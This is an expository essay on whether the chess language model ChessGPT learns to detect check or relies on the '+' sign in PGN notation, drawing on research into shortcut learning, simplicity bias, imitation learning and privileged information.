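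ChessGPT would often make moves like this if it had learned nothing about attacks on the king, but 99.6% of its moves are legal. Karvonen listed pinned pieces among the rules the larger model had learned. Karvonen and colleagues also found an SAE feature in ChessGPT that picks out moves answering a diagonal check by creating a pin, regardless of the piece or its position. The model may have used the plus sign to detect the check, but the sign doesn't show whether a particular move would block it.

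Knowledge of pins also seems to help with check. Marosi and Antal's models learned to answer checks partly from training on other positions. This benefit fell by 63% when Marosi and Antal removed training on positions where the king was not in check but a move would expose it. Removing random positions instead reduced the benefit by 33% or 19%, depending on how many they removed. If ChessGPT learns in a similar way, its practice with pins and king moves should have taught it part of what it needs to detect check.

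The overall legal rate can't show how much the model had learned about check. Suppose a tempting move that exposes the king comes up in one position out of a hundred. ChessGPT could play it 40% of the time and still make legal moves 99.6% of the time. It could also avoid many of these errors by rarely moving its king. Kutasov and Steinberg raise this possibility, though they note that the model would still risk moving a pinned piece.

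Toshniwal and colleagues provide an example of how an average can hide errors. Their model learned from 200,000 UCI games, without check signs. Prompted with the piece that the player actually moved, it left the king under attack in only 12 of 989 positions, or 1.2%. But the errors were far from evenly spread:

| Situation | Errors | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| In check | 8 | 53 |
| Not in check, moving the king | 4 | 101 |
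| Not in check, moving another piece | 0 | 835 |

The error rate in check was 15%. The lack of errors for other pieces doesn't prove that the model understood pins, because the researchers only asked about pieces that had a legal move. A pinned knight never has one, so the test left out cases where a model that missed the pin would go wrong. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that their models may imitate how players avoid check in the training games without learning a general method for avoiding it.

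In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) constructed legal games designed to make a chess model predict an illegal move. They found that none of the many models they trained was reliable, though some kinds of training helped a lot. A model can therefore predict legal moves almost every time in ordinary games and still have gaps in its knowledge of the rules.

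A fair test of ChessGPT would leave the notation unchanged and use only positions where the model isn't in check but a natural-looking move would expose its king. If it almost always avoided these moves, that would be strong evidence that it had learned to detect attacks on the king. Frequent errors would suggest that it had relied mostly on the plus sign. Neither Karvonen nor the student teams report such a test. Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the model uses the same knowledge when it has to respond to a check.

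### Is it wrong to read the sign?

ChessGPT may not be doing anything wrong. The plus sign is always correct in its training data, and a careful reader would use it too. Someone playing through a game from a book doesn't usually stop at each "+" to confirm that the king is under attack. Yusuf calls this "cheating", but the model's task was to predict the next character in correct PGN, and it did so very well. Judged by that task, the deletion test shows only that a model can predict badly when given false information.

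This argument justifies the model's inference but does little to show that it has learned the rules. A person who relies on the sign can look at the board when the sign is missing, as it sometimes will be, since FIDE lets players leave it out. ChessGPT makes an illegal move in about 40% of such cases. It may fail to detect the check, or detect it and follow the notation instead. Either way, anyone who gave it a game from a handwritten score sheet without the sign would get the same illegal moves.

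## Why would a network read the marker when it could learn the rule?

The plus sign is redundant, but it is useful to ChessGPT because the model has only eight layers to compute with, and training has to build any method for finding attacks through many small changes to the weights. The way networks learn also gives the sign an advantage over the rule.

### Information that a limited model can use

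Shannon's measure of information does not account for the computation needed to use the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with intercepted messages in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. An encrypted message carries the same Shannon information about an opponent's plans as the decrypted text, since a computer with unlimited power could break the code. Anyone with an ordinary computer can use only the decrypted text.

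Xu and colleagues therefore limit the predictor. They choose a set V of permitted predictors, which they call a predictive family, such as all linear models or all networks of a certain design. Each member *f* takes an input *x* and gives every outcome *y* a probability f[x](y). (The family must also allow a predictor to ignore its input.) The V-entropy is the average surprise, in bits, of the best predictor in the family:

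H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)].

The usable information that X provides about Y is the amount by which it lowers this figure:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the entropy for the best predictor with no input. If V contains every possible function, these formulas reduce to Shannon's. If V is smaller, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. To estimate the quantity, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, train one model with the input and another with an empty input, then compare their losses on new data.

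In chess, the model has the earlier moves whether or not it sees the plus sign, so what matters is how much the sign adds to them. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to such cases. Let G be the game text up to the end of a move, M the marker and Y the reply. Then the sign adds

I_V(M → Y | G) = H_V(Y | G) − H_V(Y | G, M).

This is zero when V is unlimited, because M is a function of G. It can be positive when the predictors in V can't reliably compute M from G. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes more generally that a feature computed from the input creates no new information but can make existing information more usable.

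According to Marosi and Antal, the player to move is in check in 7% of positions. Among predictors that can learn nothing about check from the moves, the best one always gives check a probability of 7%. Its log loss is 3.84 bits when there is a check and 0.10 bits when there isn't, which averages 0.37 bits per position. With the sign in the input, the loss is zero. The sign therefore gives these predictors roughly 0.37 bits of usable information about check per position, and gives none to predictors that already compute check perfectly.

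One problem with applying this definition to ChessGPT is that it uses the best predictor in the family, whether or not training would ever find it. Marosi and Antal's smallest model learned to answer most checks without any signs, so some setting of ChessGPT's weights probably computes check quite well. The sign may then add very little for the family of all networks like ChessGPT. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores how many examples a model needs. The sign therefore probably matters most during training, when a network that has barely begun to learn the rule can already use the sign.

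Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, include the computation used in training in their limit on a model's computation. They distinguish what remains unpredictable to a limited model from the structure the model stores in its weights, which they call epiplexity. In one experiment, they trained transformers on Lichess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final board, which can be computed easily from the moves. The other gave the final board first, so the model had to work out how the players might have reached it. The board-first games were harder to predict but had higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the models trained on them did about as well as the moves-first models on chess puzzles and significantly better at judging which side had the better position.

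A model can therefore learn less from text that is easier to predict. The same may be true of text with a marker that makes replies easier to predict, but the experiment changed the order of the text and didn't remove a marker. Finzi and colleagues also warn that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task. The difference between their two formats disappeared at small computing budgets, where the models probably learned only surface statistics.

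### A model with two features that always agree

Logistic regression with two inputs is enough to show how training can favour the marker. Let the label *y* be +1 when the king is in check and −1 when it isn't. One input is the rule feature, which equals *y*. The other is the marker feature, which equals *ay*: it is +*a* when the sign is present and −*a* when it's absent. The scale *a* stands for how easily the model can pick up the marker compared with the rule. The model computes

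z = w₁ay + w₂y

and gives check the probability σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Both weights start at zero.

Write s = yz = aw₁ + w₂ for the strength of the output in the correct direction. It is the same for every example, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−s)). With a learning rate η, each step of gradient descent changes the weights by

Δw₁ = ηaσ(−s) and Δw₂ = ησ(−s).

The marker's weight always grows *a* times as fast as the rule's. Since both started at zero, w₁ = aw₂ throughout training. The marker contributes aw₁ = a²w₂ to the output and the rule contributes w₂, so the marker's share is

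a²w₂ / (a²w₂ + w₂) = a² / (a² + 1).

When the marker's scale is a = 3, the marker supplies 90% of the output. Scale affects this share twice, because a larger input produces a larger gradient, and therefore a larger weight, and the input is then multiplied by that weight. More data of the same kind can't change the share, since every example changes the two weights in the same proportion.

The marker also slows down the learning of the rule. Both updates contain the factor σ(−s), which shrinks as the model becomes confident, and the marker makes it confident early. For very small steps, the output after training time *t* satisfies

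s + e^s = 1 + (a² + 1)t.

With a = 3, the output reaches 5 at about t = 15.2, and the rule contributes only 0.5 of that 5. A model trained for the same time on the rule feature alone would reach 2.6. The model with the marker would have to train more than a billion times as long for the rule to contribute 2.6.

The table shows what happens when the model with an output of 5 meets a check and someone changes the marker.

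| Marker input | Marker's contribution | Rule's contribution | Total | Probability of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present (+3) | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 99.3% |
| Neutral blank (0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Absence coded as "no check" (−3) | −4.5 | 0.5 | −4.0 | 1.8% |

When the marker is replaced with a neutral blank, the model still gives the right answer, but with low confidence. When a missing marker means "no check", the model confidently gives the wrong answer, even though its rule feature still works and supports the right one. Deleting the check sign from PGN is closer to the second case, because it gives ChessGPT false evidence that there is no check.

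The 90% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured anything like *a* for ChessGPT. The toy model also receives the rule feature ready-made, whereas ChessGPT has to construct it from the moves over several layers, so the marker probably has a larger head start in ChessGPT.

### Evidence from trained networks

Real networks can rely on an easy feature even more heavily than the toy model does. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predict the label but differ in simplicity. They counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary using only that feature needs fewer straight pieces to classify the data as well as the feature allows.

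In one dataset, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the picture. All four image networks tested on the dataset used only the digit. Randomly swapping the photographs didn't change their performance, while shuffling the digits reduced it to chance. One of the networks classified the photographs with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone, so they weren't too hard to learn.

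Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, where the networks ignored all the complex ones. When the researchers removed the simple feature and trained new networks on the same number of examples, these learned the complex features and got every answer right. In another test, the simple feature predicted the right answer only 95% of the time, while the complex ones always did. The networks still used the simple feature and scored about 95%.

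Shah and colleagues also proved that a small network trained in a particular way comes to rely almost entirely on the simple feature. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later gave a general definition of this bias and proved that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer.

The shrinking factor σ(−s) in the toy model is a simple case of what *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named gradient starvation. Once a network classifies an example confidently using one feature, the example produces little gradient for learning another. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses this effect for cross-entropy, the loss that language models also use. In a simplified setting with two coupled features, it proves that strengthening the dominant feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. In an experiment with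 points on a plane, the network used both directions to separate two classes until a slight shift made them separable by a straight line. It then used almost only the horizontal position. Neither longer training nor several standard forms of regularization restored its use of the second direction.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) from its *availability* (how easily a model can extract it). They generated data from two hidden features and made one more available by scaling it up. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the larger one. When the difference in scale was large enough, they relied on the larger one even if it was less predictive, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Making an object bigger in an image had a similar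 effect.

The plus sign is easier to detect than the attack it marks. It is always the same character and comes just before the reply, while finding the attack may require information from dozens of earlier moves. In ordinary PGN the sign is also perfectly reliable, so a network loses no accuracy by using it to detect check.

The toy model is a logistic regression, which is linear, and it favors the more available feature. Hermann and colleagues, however, found linear models relatively unbiased and proved that linear networks have no availability bias under their assumptions. The difference comes from the data. In their data, the two features make partly independent errors, so one particular combination of them predicts best. A linear model trained long enough can reach that combination whatever the features' scales, because it can give a larger feature a smaller weight. In the toy model,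 both features always indicate the same answer, so any positive weights classify every example correctly, and the result depends on where training starts and which weight grows faster. Correct PGN is like the toy model in this respect, because the sign and the check always match.

Linear networks can also favour shortcuts because of how quickly they learn them. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed cases where most training examples share a shortcut. They divided what a network learns into components, each with an eigenvalue λ. The error in a component shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time, so the network learns components with larger eigenvalues faster. Shortcut components had larger eigenvalues, and they still had more influence after training. Earlier work had mainly attributed shortcuts to training's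 tendency to find the widest margin between classes, but Lim and colleagues showed that shortcuts can keep their greater influence even when a training method controls the margin.

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers that predict one label from artificial features or pictures. It makes a notation shortcut in ChessGPT plausible, but a bias as extreme as the one Shah and colleagues found would leave the model with no knowledge of check. That is hard to reconcile with its 97% score at predicting the check sign. ChessGPT's training differs from the classifiers' because the sign is both an input and something the model has to predict.

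### How the correct answer can get in the way

Language models can also learn shortcuts from their own training targets. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) showed this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* with a simple puzzle on a *path-star graph*, in which several separate paths lead outward from a central starting point. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the start, and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path from the start to the goal.

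Suppose point 5 is the start and 22 is the goal. One path goes 5, 12, 40, 7 and the other goes 5, 31, 9, 22. Choosing 31 rather than 12 as the second point requires tracing the path back from 22 through 9. The remaining points are easy to predict. Given 31, a model can find the connection that starts there and copy the number at its other end, which is 9.

Teacher forcing supplies the information this requires. When the model predicts 9 during training, its input already contains the correct 31, so it never needs to find the path from the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after the horse. As with the plus sign, more examples don't help, because the input always contains the correct earlier answer.

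The cheat then makes the first choice much harder to learn. If the model had to find the whole path, every point on it would train the model to trace back one step. Once the model can copy all the later points, only the first choice still requires tracing the path, and that choice is right only if every step of the tracing is right. With |C| candidate operations for each of *l* steps, the model may have to search through |C|^l combinations, which is 100,000 for ten operations and five steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove an exponential bound of this kind under certain assumptions.

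The researchers trained several models on 200,000 of these puzzles, including a pretrained GPT-2 and a model that uses a different architecture, Mamba. The models fitted the training examples perfectly. On new puzzles of the same size and shape, their accuracy was about 1/*d*, the same as random guessing, where *d* is the number of paths from the start. When given a randomly chosen first point, the models followed that path to its end almost 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

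To remove the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the answer in the model's input with copies of a blank symbol and trained the model to predict all of the points at once. This multi-token method worked on some of the easier graphs, where the models also learned to choose the right first point. During training, accuracy rose first on the later points, which suggests that the models were working backwards from the goal. But on most graphs, the task became too hard for the models to fit even the training data. Making the models write the path backwards from the goal was much simpler and worked better. With this change, even small models trained from scratch could solve the puzzle.

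### Why chess still teaches check

In chess, the plus sign allows a similar shortcut, because teacher forcing puts the correct sign into the input before the model predicts the reply. But the consequences should be milder.

The sign depends only on earlier moves, just as each point in the reversed path follows from what comes before it. To detect a check, the model has to represent where the pieces are and how they move. It needs the same information to predict ordinary moves, most of which have nothing to do with check, so learning to predict those moves also helps it detect checks.

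ChessGPT also has to predict after every move whether a plus sign comes next, so a game with 40 moves by each side gives it about 80 training signals about check. This is a small version of a task that the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever described, in a comparison Finzi and colleagues quote. A model reading a murder mystery has to predict the criminal's name just before the text reveals it, which it can do only by working out the answer from the evidence.

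Reading the check sign removes part of the training signal from replies. Without the sign, every reply to check would also train the model to detect the check. Because teacher forcing supplies the correct sign during training, the model can learn to respond without finding the attack again. The reply still teaches it something about attacks, because the sign doesn't show where the check comes from. In the queen check on h4, the model still has to work out that e2 is safe for the king and f2 isn't.

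### When more information makes driving worse

Imitation learning trains a system on recordings of what an expert saw and did, so that it takes similar actions in similar situations. ChessGPT's training is much the same, with human players as the experts. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that adding information to the input can make such a system worse.

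Their main example is a car that learns from a human driver. One network sees the road and a dashboard with a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Another sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings of the driver well. On the road, the first network drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the light is still off because the car hasn't started to brake, so the network doesn't brake. The second network has to learn to brake for the pedestrian instead, and it drives well.

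De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the expert's previous action to the input in several standard control tasks. In three Atari games, they displayed this action as a small number on the screen. The expert often repeats an action, so the previous action is a good predictor of the next one. Networks with and without the previous action had nearly zero error on new recordings from the expert. When the networks acted for themselves, those with the previous action either needed many more recordings to do as well as the others or failed completely. In Pong, adding the number lowered the error on the expert's recordings but also lowered the score in play.

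They also reproduce results from an experiment by Wang and colleagues that compared two networks in a realistic driving simulator. Both networks saw the scene from above, and one also received a history of the car's recent positions.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on recorded driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
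| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with the history predicted the expert's actions better than the network without it, but covered little more than half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. Choosing the network with the lower error on recordings would therefore have meant choosing the one that drove worse. The collision counts varied widely, with a reported spread of 5.72 for the network with the history and 2.55 for the other, so they are less convincing alone than together with the other results.

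The plus sign is a better cue than the brake light in one way, because it shows a fact about the position that the player has to respond to, whereas the brake light shows what the driver has already decided. A network that uses the sign can therefore keep playing well as long as someone or something keeps writing it correctly. But neither cue passes de Haan and colleagues' test for a true cause, since switching the light on by hand wouldn't make a good driver brake and adding a plus sign to a move doesn't change which replies are legal.

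### Confusion or feedback?

Researchers disagree about why imitation fails in these cases. According to de Haan and colleagues, the network has mistaken a correlate of the expert's action for its cause. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, report that one earlier work denied this and blamed *covariate shift* driven by feedback. Covariate shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in training and in use. Feedback can cause it because the system's actions affect its later inputs, so a small mistake can lead to an unfamiliar situation and then to a larger mistake.

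The brake-light example involves both problems, because the network relies on the wrong cue and its own failure to brake keeps the light off, which leads it to keep driving. Guo and colleagues describe a similar case, the inertia problem, in which a network given the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. They consider such failures a persistent risk in imitation learning, whatever they are called, and say that no fix for one case has been shown to work for another.

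*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) lists other causes, such as noise that persists over time and facts that only the expert knows. It treats many of these, including causal confusion, as special cases of one mathematical framework based on hidden factors that affect both the inputs and the expert's actions. If that is right, part of the dispute is about which step in the same causal process to call the cause.

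Testing a network on recordings can partly separate the two explanations. If the network fails when someone covers the brake light in a recording of the expert, its own earlier actions can't be responsible, because it hasn't taken any. In the deletion tests on ChessGPT, the input moves likewise come from a fixed text and the model predicts only the next one, so feedback can't explain the drop in legal moves. Covariate shift still might, because a check written without its sign is off-distribution, but the person running the test causes that shift.

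If ChessGPT wrote both sides of a game, it would read its own plus signs, and any it left out could lead to illegal replies. It fails to predict about 3% of them. If each missing sign made about 40% of replies illegal, as deleting the sign does, about 1.2% of checks would lead to an illegal reply because of a missing sign. The real figure may be higher, because the checks the model fails to mark are probably also the hardest for it to detect from the pieces.

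## What changes when the marker is left out of training, or shown only some of the time?

ChessGPT could rely on the plus sign because every check in its training games had one. The Oxford team tried to break this dependence by deleting all the plus signs from 10,000 games and fine-tuning the model on them. Yusuf reports that the fine-tuned model answered most checks with legal moves even without the sign.

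| In check positions | Original model | After fine-tuning without "+" |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves, sign present | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| Legal moves, sign deleted | 57.6% | 92.2% |
| Gap between the two | 41.7 points | 5.7 points |
| Same move with and without the sign | 43.2% | 63.0% |

Yusuf calls this an 86% reduction in the gap:

(41.7 − 5.7) / 41.7 = 36.0 / 41.7 ≈ 0.86.

Only 1.4 points of the 36-point reduction in the gap came from the model getting worse with the sign present. The rest came from improvement without the sign, where the share of illegal moves fell by 82%, from 42.4% to 7.8%.

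The rise in agreement is less impressive than it looks. If the model plays the same move with and without the sign, that move is either legal both times or illegal both times. At most 2.1% of the fine-tuned model's moves were illegal both times, so at least 60.9% were identical and legal. But 92.2% of its moves without the sign were legal, which means that about a third of those differed from the move it chose with the sign. For the original model, the figure was about a quarter. Agreement therefore rose because the model made fewer illegal moves, and the sign still affected which legal move it chose. (This assumes that all the figures come from the same positions. The original model's legal moves may also have come mostly from easier positions with one obvious reply.)

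### Did 10,000 games teach the model what check is?

Luck can't explain the fine-tuned model's 92.2% accuracy. With *A* = 0.922, the earlier formula for the share of checks that a model detects and answers, k = (A − c) / (1 − c), falls from 92% to 82% as the share of lucky legal moves, *c*, rises from 7% to 57.6%. So the model finds most checks from the moves alone, though it's less clear whether it learned to do this during fine-tuning.

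Yusuf thinks fine-tuning "forced the model to develop an alternative pathway" that computes checks from the pieces. But Kutasov and Steinberg found that ChessGPT could already predict about 97% of the plus signs that mark check, so it may have had most of this ability before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may only have taught the model to use that ability when choosing a reply.

An even smaller change in the model could have been enough. In ordinary PGN, a missing check sign is nearly conclusive evidence that there is no check. In the stripped games it is not evidence either way, because no move has a sign. A model that already gave odds of 32 to 1 in favor of check, based on the moves, would only have to stop lowering those odds when the sign was missing.

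The small amount of additional training also suggests that ChessGPT had already learned to track where the pieces are during its original training on 16 million games. The team used only about 10,000 games, too few for a model to learn chess from scratch. When Toshniwal and colleagues trained a larger network on 15,000 games, it chose a legal destination only 74.0% of the time, even when given the piece to move.

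The speed of the recovery doesn't prove that the model also brought its knowledge of check. If about 7% of positions are checks and each side makes 40 moves per game, 10,000 games contain roughly 56,000 replies to check. Marosi and Antal greatly improved a model's replies to knight checks with only 3,072 examples, so a model that tracks the pieces well could learn a lot about check from 56,000. An existing ability still seems the more likely explanation, mainly because of the 97%.

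A better test would be to take a model that tracks the pieces but has never seen a check, and fine-tune it on the same 10,000 games. If ChessGPT improved much faster than that model, it could probably find attacks already. Testing after 100 or 1,000 games would also help, because learning to ignore a missing sign should take fewer examples than learning to find attacks.

Yusuf doesn't mention the most basic control, which is fine-tuning on the same games with the plus signs kept. If accuracy without the sign stayed near 57.6% after that training, deleting the signs must have caused the improvement. If accuracy rose, the extra training would explain some of the improvement. Yusuf also doesn't say whether the test positions came from games outside the fine-tuning set, or how often the fine-tuned model makes legal moves when it isn't in check.

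The team also does not break down the results by type of check. In a discovered check, a piece moves out of the way and the piece behind it gives check. In a double check, two pieces attack the king at once and only a king move is legal. A pawn can also give check by becoming a knight, and castling can give check with the rook. If such checks made up 5% of the test and the model failed on every one, it could still score 95%. A model that had learned only that a queen or rook landing near the king is dangerous might do well on average and fail on these.

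### Two runs that broke the model

The Oxford team also fine-tuned ChessGPT on two other kinds of altered games, with much worse results.

In one experiment, the team added plus signs at random where there was no check, then measured how many of the model's moves were legal in normal positions. Only 50% to 51% were, regardless of whether the team kept the real signs or whether the false ones were present. Yusuf concludes that the model relies on the sign so heavily that corrupting it "breaks everything".

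It is hard to believe that losing a useful cue for check would make half of the model's moves in normal positions illegal. A model should learn to ignore a sign that appears at random, and the model trained without any signs still answered 92.2% of checks legally. Normal positions should also be easier than checks, because far more moves are legal and the model doesn't need a sign to find one.

In the other experiment, the team removed the capture marker "x". After the model was fine-tuned on 1,000 games without it, about 44% of its moves were legal, whether or not the test games had the marker. After 10,000 games, about 49% were legal with the marker and 45% without.

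Yusuf suggests that "x" may matter more than "+" because it comes in the middle of a move and changes its structure. But when the team deleted "x" from the original model's input, 89.6% of its moves were still legal, even without training on such games. Training on them halved that rate, when it should have helped. Models trained on UCI notation, which has no capture marker, also learn to make legal moves.

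A fault in the training set-up would explain both results better. Two very different changes to the data left the model with similar scores, between 44% and 51%, and 1,000 games were enough to cause the drop. If the learning rate was too high, each training step could have changed the weights so much that the model lost what it had learned. A mistake in editing the games could also have scrambled the text, or the scoring code could have rejected legal moves that the model wrote in its new notation. Yusuf similarly suggests that the set-up may not have been appropriate for captures.

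The successful run without plus signs suggests that the experiments didn't all share a fault, since a shared fault should have broken that model too. Any fault would have to be in something that differed between runs, and Yusuf doesn't give the learning rates, the number of passes through the data or the code for editing the games. The similar scores could also be a coincidence. Fine-tuning on unaltered games with the settings from each failed run would help settle this, because if the model still fell to about 50%, the altered notation wouldn't be the cause.

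### Labels that appear at random

UCI notation doesn't name the piece that moves, so Toshniwal and colleagues added a letter for the piece before some of the moves in the training data. For example, "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3" might become "e2e4 P e7e5 g1f3", where P stands for pawn. Each move had the same probability *p* of getting a label, and the game history at test time had no labels. They call this method *randomly annotated piece type*, or RAP.

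The labels were introduced partly to test whether the model tracks where the pieces are. If a researcher adds "N" (for knight) after a game's moves, the model has to continue with a square, and a model that has tracked the knights will predict a square that holds one.

Like the capture marker, a piece label narrows down the next move when it appears. It becomes redundant once the starting square follows, because the earlier moves determine which piece stands there.

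The researchers trained 12-layer networks from scratch on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 games. They tested each network on 1,000 positions, again giving it the starting square of the player's move. They also measured *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the average loss per move. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely moves. The table gives legal-move accuracy, with perplexity in brackets.

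| Training games | No labels | Labels on some moves in training, none at test | Labels on every move in training and at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% (23.6) | 88.4% (15.9) | 87.0% (16.2) |
| 50,000 | 92.9% (11.6) | 94.9% (10.4) | 94.7% (10.0) |
| 200,000 | 97.7% (7.7) | 97.0% (7.4) | 98.2% (7.2) |

When the model trained on 15,000 games, including occasional labels cut illegal moves by more than half, even though the model had no labels at test time. It did about as well as a model that always had them. The benefit shrank with more data, and at 200,000 games the difference in legal moves was small enough that it could have been due to chance. ChessGPT trained on 80 times as many games, so occasional labels might not have made it better at tracking the pieces.

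Toshniwal and colleagues tried values of *p* from 5% to 100% and chose the one with the lowest perplexity on games held back from training. The best value was 25% for the two smaller training sets and 15% for the largest. At 100%, perplexity was so high that they left that result off their graph.

The model trained at 100% is trained on the same text as the one in the table's last column. With 15,000 games, a model trained this way has a perplexity of 16.2 when the labels are present at test time and does very badly when they aren't. ChessGPT depends on the plus sign in the same way.

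### Why an occasional label helps

Suppose a knight has gone from g1 to f3 and the model has to predict where the piece on f3 can go. If every move is labeled with its piece, the text includes "N g1f3", so the model can look for the last move that ended on f3 and copy the letter in front of it. It doesn't need to use the fact that a knight starts on g1. If the piece has moved five times, the shortcut still takes one step. Without labels, the model would have to trace the piece back through all five moves to identify it.

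With labels on only a quarter of the moves, this lookup fails most of the time, so the model has to learn to track the pieces. The labels that do appear give it extra practice. After "N", the model has to predict the square of a knight, and it is penalized heavily if it has lost track of the knights. Ordinary UCI text has no separate prediction of this kind. Toshniwal and colleagues probably mean this extra practice when they suggest that the labels provide additional supervision. They explain the best values of *p* as a compromise, because rare labels provide too little supervision and frequent ones make the training text too different from the test.

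The logistic regression from the previous section shows why hiding the marker some of the time protects the rule. Let the marker appear in a share *p* of the examples, and set its input to a neutral 0 in the rest. The rule's weight w₂ then grows at the rate

dw₂/dt = pσ(−s) + (1 − p)σ(−w₂),

where *s* is the combined output of the marker and the rule. Once the model can rely on the marker, the first term almost disappears. The second doesn't depend on the marker, so it keeps training the rule until the rule works alone. It follows that

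w₂ + e^(w₂) ≥ 1 + (1 − p)t.

So the rule takes at most 1 / (1 − *p*) times as long to reach any given strength as it would without a marker. That is at most a third longer when *p* is 25% and at most ten times as long when *p* is 90%, but there is no such limit when *p* is 100%.

Random omission also makes a missing plus sign weaker evidence against check. If the training games marked only a share *p* of checks, a missing sign would multiply the odds of check by 1 − *p* instead of by zero. With *p* at 25%, a model that put the odds of check at 32 to 1 based on the moves would lower them to 24 to 1 and still treat the position as check. Neither the Oxford team nor Toshniwal and colleagues tried this with the plus sign.

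The toy model doesn't explain why training at *p* = 75% was worse than at 25%, since both leave some examples unmarked. The likely reason is that each training move is labeled independently, while the test positions follow 51 to 100 moves with no labels at all. Even at 25%, the chance that 51 moves in a row have no labels is less than one in a million (0.75⁵¹ ≈ 0.0000004), so the test text was off-distribution for the models trained at 25% too, and they still did well. Unfamiliar notation doesn't always make a model fail, but it is more likely to when nearly every move in training had a label.

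Random labels mostly taught the model which piece stands on a square. With 15,000 training games, they cut the number of moves that the piece could never make, such as a bishop moving sideways, from 168 to 20. The number of moves that left the player's own king in check barely changed, from 40 to 38, and the number that passed through another piece rose from 48 to 58. Some of that rise may come from how the researchers sorted the errors, because a model that stops moving bishops sideways has more chances to move them through other pieces. But knowing which piece stands on a square wasn't enough to teach the model to detect attacks on the king.

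*Baked-in State Probing*, a follow-up by Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022), applies the same idea to ordinary language. Giving models the state of the world described in a text, but only during training, significantly improved their tracking of that state and the quality of the text they wrote.

### Information available only in training

RAP is an example of *learning using privileged information*, which Vapnik and Vashist (2009) proposed in *A new learning paradigm* to give machines some of what a good teacher gives a student. The teacher supplies explanations, comments and comparisons along with the right answers, and the student later has to work without them.

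Classifiers usually train on pairs (x, y) of an input and a label. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) describes training on triplets (x, x\*, y), where x\* is the privileged information. In one example, x is a biopsy image, y is whether it shows cancer, and x\* is a pathologist's written report. The aim is still a rule that works from the image alone, because a surgeon may need an answer before a pathologist can write anything.

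In theory, the extra information can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. If no available rule classifies the examples perfectly, the bound on a learner's excess error shrinks roughly as 1/√n with *n* examples. If an ideal teacher revealed how badly the best rule does on each example, the bound would shrink roughly as 1/n instead. Vapnik and Izmailov illustrate the difference with a learner that needs 320 examples instead of 100,000. Real teachers don't know these values, so this is a best case.

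In their method, one function makes the decision from *x*, and a separate function uses x\* during training to estimate how hard each example is. The decision function never receives x\*, so it can't learn to depend on x\*. ChessGPT has no such separation, because it reads the plus sign along with the moves.

Language models that learn from privileged information usually read it in their input too, so they need some other protection. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) train a single model in two roles. As the teacher, it sees hints taken from a stronger model's successful attempts at a task, such as the list of tools that model used. As the student, it gets the same task without the hints and learns from the teacher's successful attempts. The training objective is

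J = αJ(teacher) + (1 − α)J(student),

where α sets the balance between the roles. A penalty also keeps the teacher from behaving in ways that the student would find very unlikely. In early experiments, training the teacher first and the student afterwards worked less well. Penaloza and colleagues also found that hints can change the model's behaviour so much that the ability becomes hard to transfer to the student.

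The content of a hint also matters. *DOPD* (2026) compared several kinds of privileged information for training a student language model to imitate another model. Giving the final answer made the student overfit to it and do worse than with no extra information. Outlining the steps without carrying them out worked best, with gains of 8.3 and 10.4 points. A plus sign is more like the final answer, because it marks a check without showing which piece attacks the king. A piece label gives the model a fact it can use to work out the legal moves. *PG-SFT* (2026) cites other work in which stronger privileged information didn't produce better students.

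Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) ran the closest parallel to the Oxford fine-tuning in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put the web address of the source site, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each training document, then left the addresses out when they tested the models on ten tasks. Each model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens.

| Addresses in training | Average score without addresses |
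|---|---|
| Never | 55.7 |
| On every document | 50.3 |
| On 90% of documents, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
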